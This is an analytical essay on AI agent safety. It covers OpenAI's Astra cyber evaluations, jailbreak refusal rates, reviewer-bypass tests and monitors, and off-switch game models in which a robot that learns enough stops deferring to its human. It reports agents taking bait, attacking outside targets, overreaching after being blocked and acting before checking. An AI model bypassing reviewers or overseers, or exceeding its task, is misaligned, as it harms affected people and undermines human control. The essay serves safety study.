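Evaluators also have to consider propensity when choosing between systems that could all do damage. In OpenAI's bait test, for example, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went for the bait in 56% of runs and the more capable Astra never did. If a company needed one of them for work near sensitive systems, an evaluator who looked only at capability would choose Sol as the less capable system. That would probably be a mistake, even though Astra may have suspected a test.

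It works best to evaluate capability and access first, because the amount of harm possible determines how much evidence of good behaviour the administrator should ask for. Company A can manage with a few hundred clean runs and some insurance. No realistic number of runs would be enough for Company B, so it should first change what its system can access.

### What happened when OpenAI could no longer rule out the capability

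A developer can most easily defend a release by showing that the model can't do serious harm. OpenAI could no longer make that argument about Astra's hacking skills after August 7, 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company tightened its precautions before it had established that the model was that capable, which put the burden of proof in the right place.

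OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to build attacks from known flaws, and it scored 100%. The company was concerned that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary account full control. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

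The company released Astra two days later anyway. It could no longer argue that the model was unable to do severe harm, so it had to argue that its safeguards would prevent such harm. It considered the danger that people would misuse Astra separately from the danger that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for.

OpenAI relied on refusals, automatic filters and limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities to prevent misuse. In a test that used *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting forbidden help from a model, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can keep trying until a request succeeds, so refusals alone would not be enough. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

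OpenAI had to rely partly on propensity tests to assess the risk of unauthorised actions. Besides the bait test, it gave models office tasks in which an automatic reviewer had just blocked an action they tried. A model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer way, and failed if it retried a similar command or used a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than hacking exercises are, so they are more relevant to an office assistant. But Astra did attack outside targets in some of AISI's simulated hacking exercises, so its clean results don't show that it stays within its task everywhere.

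OpenAI supplemented those results with monitors that check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. During development, it had already held back some training while it improved isolation and monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also lists encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) among the new restrictions.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with cybersecurity. People who use ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but when a company's own software calls the model, the task stops.

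Most of these limits apply to who uses Astra and what they ask it to do. They don't change what Astra can read in a customer's office. If Company B installed Astra, the finance login would still be on the shared drive, and Astra wouldn't need advanced hacking skills to use it. Only Company B could make the payment impossible, though OpenAI's monitor might stop it.

Testing a dangerous capability also creates a risk that doesn't exist in normal use. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it had switched them off for that evaluation. A capability test that deliberately removes safeguards therefore needs tighter limits on access than an ordinary deployment.

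By September 22, soon after Astra's release, OpenAI had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card. On September 29, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing capabilities, but an always-on agent has more time to gather information, and people may connect it to more of their accounts than they would connect to a chatbot.

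## What limits on information cost, and when more information is safer

If a company limits what its AI assistant can read, the assistant has fewer means of doing deliberate harm but may do more harm by mistake. For example, it may destroy a colleague's work by deleting a folder without checking who uses it. Anyone assessing the dangers of information gathering therefore also has to consider the accidents it prevents.

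### Agents that act too soon

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair were nearly identical, but one contained a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory instructions. An agent passed a pair only if it carried out the ordinary task and refused or asked for clarification on the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. In one travel task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. If they had checked the instructions first, the traveller would have kept the original booking.

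More reading would not have prevented many of the other failures. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output and continued anyway. Newer models may do better than those in the test, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But Liu and colleagues found that a model's skill at completing tasks only weakly predicted its skill at stopping.

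Asking questions helps when the instructions are incomplete. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two important details from the instructions for tasks that models could already do. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% with full instructions, 60.5% with one detail missing and 38.7% with two. When it could question a simulated user, those last two figures rose to 73.7% and 80.6%. The other four models tested on these tasks also improved. These figures measure success rather than harm, and the simulated user always had the missing detail, whereas a busy colleague might not.

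Questions also interrupt people, delay the work and, if there are too many, reduce the user's trust. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too often and Gemini models too rarely. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report that telling a model to ask isn't enough, because their models then asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They propose training a model with a reward that depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This reward resembles the value of information but measures accuracy instead of utility. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which an agent asks only if the answer should reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants and help it use its tools.

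Extra information can make an agent's work worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 incomplete software tasks, reports that unnecessary questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result, because the answers add irrelevant material to the agent's context.

An agent's own questions may matter most on difficult tasks, where people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's findings on agents' tool calls through its public API. Some form of human oversight covers 87% of calls in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. During complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than users interrupt it.

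A simple program can also check an agent's actions before they run. The one tested in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds. Many of the invalid commands would have produced an error message anyway, so the stronger evidence comes from Althoubi's tests of file edits. If an agent asks to replace lines 40–52 and somebody has since added a line above them, the edit overwrites the wrong text. Edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. If the edit instead quotes the text to be replaced, a program can look for that text in the current file. A version that rejected the edit whenever the match was uncertain made one silent error in 8,320 trials. Such programs guard against mistakes, but Althoubi assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around them.

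These agents became more reliable by learning specific facts, such as a missing detail or the current text of a file. The evidence therefore supports letting an agent read whatever is relevant to its next step, especially if the step is hard to reverse. It does not support broader access, such as connecting a whole mailbox to book one meeting.

### The off-switch game

An agent can also learn from a person's decision to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but only she knows U. It has three options:

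- It can act at once, bypassing her.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot's probability distribution for U is uniform from −1 to +1. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action only when U is positive. That happens half the time, and U then averages 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.25. The human's decision gives the robot free information about U, which is worth 0.25.

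Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options as

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0)}

The left-hand term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the right-hand term is what it gains by waiting instead of acting at once. Both are 0.25 in the example. If the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

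Now suppose the robot reads the human's email and learns enough to narrow U to between −0.2 and +1. Later it becomes certain that U is 0.4. The table also includes a human who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time.

| Robot's belief about U | Acting at once | Waiting for a human who is always right | Waiting for a human who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
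| Anywhere from −0.2 to +1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Exactly 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Once the robot is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for even a perfect human, and it does worse by waiting for a fallible one. In the middle row, the robot still estimates a one-in-six chance that the action is harmful, but it expects to serve the human better by bypassing her. Learning about people can therefore remove a well-meaning agent's reason to defer to them, even if everything it learns is true.

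Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is the rate at which it rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more if the robot is less certain or the human is better at telling good actions from bad ones. It is worth less if the robot already has a strong view and expects her to overrule it. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

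Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

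A robot that learns what people want by watching their choices will always have some uncertainty left. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot that learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto by seeing which of two recipes she prefers. However many comparisons it sees, it can learn only the order of her preferences, not their strength. This remaining uncertainty is unlikely to preserve the robot's reason to defer to her, because the order is enough to decide whether she would prefer a new recipe to her usual one.

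The game also leaves out other ways to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information about U might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An office assistant with access to a year of someone's email has such a source. The argument also assumes that the agent wants what the human wants. A hostile agent might be just as unsure about the human's preferences, but that uncertainty would give it no reason to let her stop it.

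#### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that even an AI that shares a perfectly rational human's goals may do best by not asking her.

In their example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

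| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only when her computer runs version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. If the AI could tell her which code it had, she would approve only when the code matched her computer. The AI could then ask every time, and the average would rise to 2.

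An assistant that has read files its user hasn't can restore its reason to defer by telling the user everything relevant it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a rational human who knows all that it knows. Narrowing the gap in information without closing it is less dependable, because in some games the AI defers less often when the human is given more information or the AI is given less. An administrator therefore can't assume that restricting what an assistant reads will make it more willing to ask.

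### Least privilege and data minimisation

Least privilege is similar to *data minimisation*, a principle in European data-protection law that limits the use of personal data to what a stated purpose requires. An administrator could apply both principles to the office assistant by replacing its access to the mailbox and the shared drive with a view of five calendars that shows only when each person is free or busy.

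The permission system would then keep the finance login, the redundancy plan and strangers' emails from the assistant, whatever its goal. This wouldn't hinder the task, because the assistant needs the calendars only to see whether everyone is free. The drawback is that the administrator has to spend time choosing the right permissions.

Limits on information do more harm when nobody can predict which facts a task will require. When Pu and colleagues withheld a single detail, the success rates of their five models fell by about 40 to 55 percentage points. This is a rough guide to the harm and close to a worst case, because they chose the details for their importance. But the models regained part of the loss by asking, so narrow permissions should also do less harm if the assistant can ask for what it lacks.

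Letting agents ask for more access may also prevent worse behaviour, since agents such as the one that got into the Medicare portal mostly overreached after something blocked them. An administrator who narrows an assistant's access could let it request a particular file, and could approve the request for one task only. This fails if the administrator approves every request without reading it.

#### Working out what the permissions hide

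An assistant may be able to infer a withheld fact from facts it is allowed to see. Suppose 2% of employees are having regular hospital treatment, and 90% of them have the same morning blocked out every week, compared with 5% of other employees. When the assistant sees a calendar with this pattern, the chance that its owner is in treatment rises from 2% to about 27%, even though every entry shows only "busy".

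The calendar software could reveal less by returning only the times when all five people are free, which would still be enough to book the meeting. But if the assistant asks once for all five people and again for four of them, any time that appears only in the second answer is one when the fifth person is busy. With enough such requests, the assistant could reconstruct much of her calendar. The software could limit the number of requests or refuse groups that differ by one person, but either rule would sometimes hinder a genuine attempt to move a meeting.

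### Removing an input

An agent can respond to a fact without seeing it. In the university admissions example, a change in an applicant's race could change which high school the applicant attends, which could then change the predicted grade.

A fact has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in that fact. The agent needs both a reason to respond and a means of doing so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose sensors are broken beyond repair. The pilot would still benefit from knowing the altitude, and so would have a reason to respond to it, but would have no means of doing so.

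Everitt and colleagues prove a test that requires only a causal influence diagram:

1. Remove every arrow into the decision from an observation that adds no useful news about utility.
2. Look for a route that follows the remaining arrows from the fact to the decision. A response incentive is possible if there is such a route, and impossible if there isn't.

In the grade example, the arrow from gender to the prediction disappears, but the route from race through the high school remains. Everitt and colleagues also prove that if there is a response incentive on race, every optimal predictor is unfair with respect to race, meaning that some applicants would get a different prediction if their race had been different. If the university stops giving the model each applicant's high school, both the route and the incentive disappear.

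This makes the university's predictions less accurate whenever the high school helps to predict grades. Everitt and colleagues don't measure the loss, which would depend on how much schools differ. They also warn that a sensitive fact can still affect the model through an unexpected correlation with another input. For example, if the university later added applicants' postcodes, and postcodes were related to both race and schooling, the model might respond to race again.

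Some responses are desirable. When a colleague's illness changes her calendar, the assistant schedules the meeting around her hospital appointments, so it responds to the illness without knowing about it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which an AI system should have an incentive to respond to. Designers should therefore check which useful responses depend on an input before removing it.

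### Withholding knowledge during training

Permissions control what an agent can look up, but a language model also retains a great deal of information from its training. Developers can limit this by filtering the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text on the subject. The filtered models were far more resistant to this than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after ordinary training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

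Filtering is most useful against people who download a model and remove its safeguards. It limits an agent with a search tool much less, because the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt. These models were small by current standards, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter leaves in.

#### Avoiding models of people

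Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, suggested that researchers give more attention to AI systems that work without modelling people. Such a system might design machine parts or prove theorems using no data about human behaviour, so it would have little basis for manipulating its overseers. The paper also raised the concern that if developers build a system to produce what people approve of, human approval becomes a less independent check on its work and weaker evidence that the work is good.

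Withholding information about people from AI systems would make most present-day products much less useful. An office assistant, for example, needs to know that people dislike meetings at seven in the morning. Any model trained on human writing also learns about people whether or not its developers want it to. Even if they removed every document about psychology, the model would learn much of the same information from novels and emails.

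This proposal also conflicts with the off-switch game, in which a robot defers to people because it treats a press of the off switch as evidence that its action was bad. A robot that knows nothing about people can't become so sure of their wishes that it stops deferring, but it can't make this inference either. Its developers would need another way to make it accept being stopped.

### Systems that answer questions but do not act

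*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes limiting an AI system's actions instead of its knowledge. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. The system could know a great deal about the world, but it would have no goals to pursue there and so no reason of its own to seek more information.

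A company that used a Scientist AI for scheduling would have to send its own invitations, and this kind of burden grows with the amount of work people want to delegate. The limit is also easy to undo. A programmer could write software that queries the system for the action that would best achieve some goal and then carries it out, which would create an agent with all of the system's knowledge. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI as capable as the leading agents, so nobody has measured how much the design reduces performance.

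Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that another agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. Althoubi's program can check a command by looking only at the command and the computer it will run on, but a guardrail that judged harm would need much more information. To decide whether the office assistant should send an attachment, for example, it would have to read the attachment and find out who the recipients were. Software would then read more of the company's files, but the guardrail itself couldn't send them to anyone.
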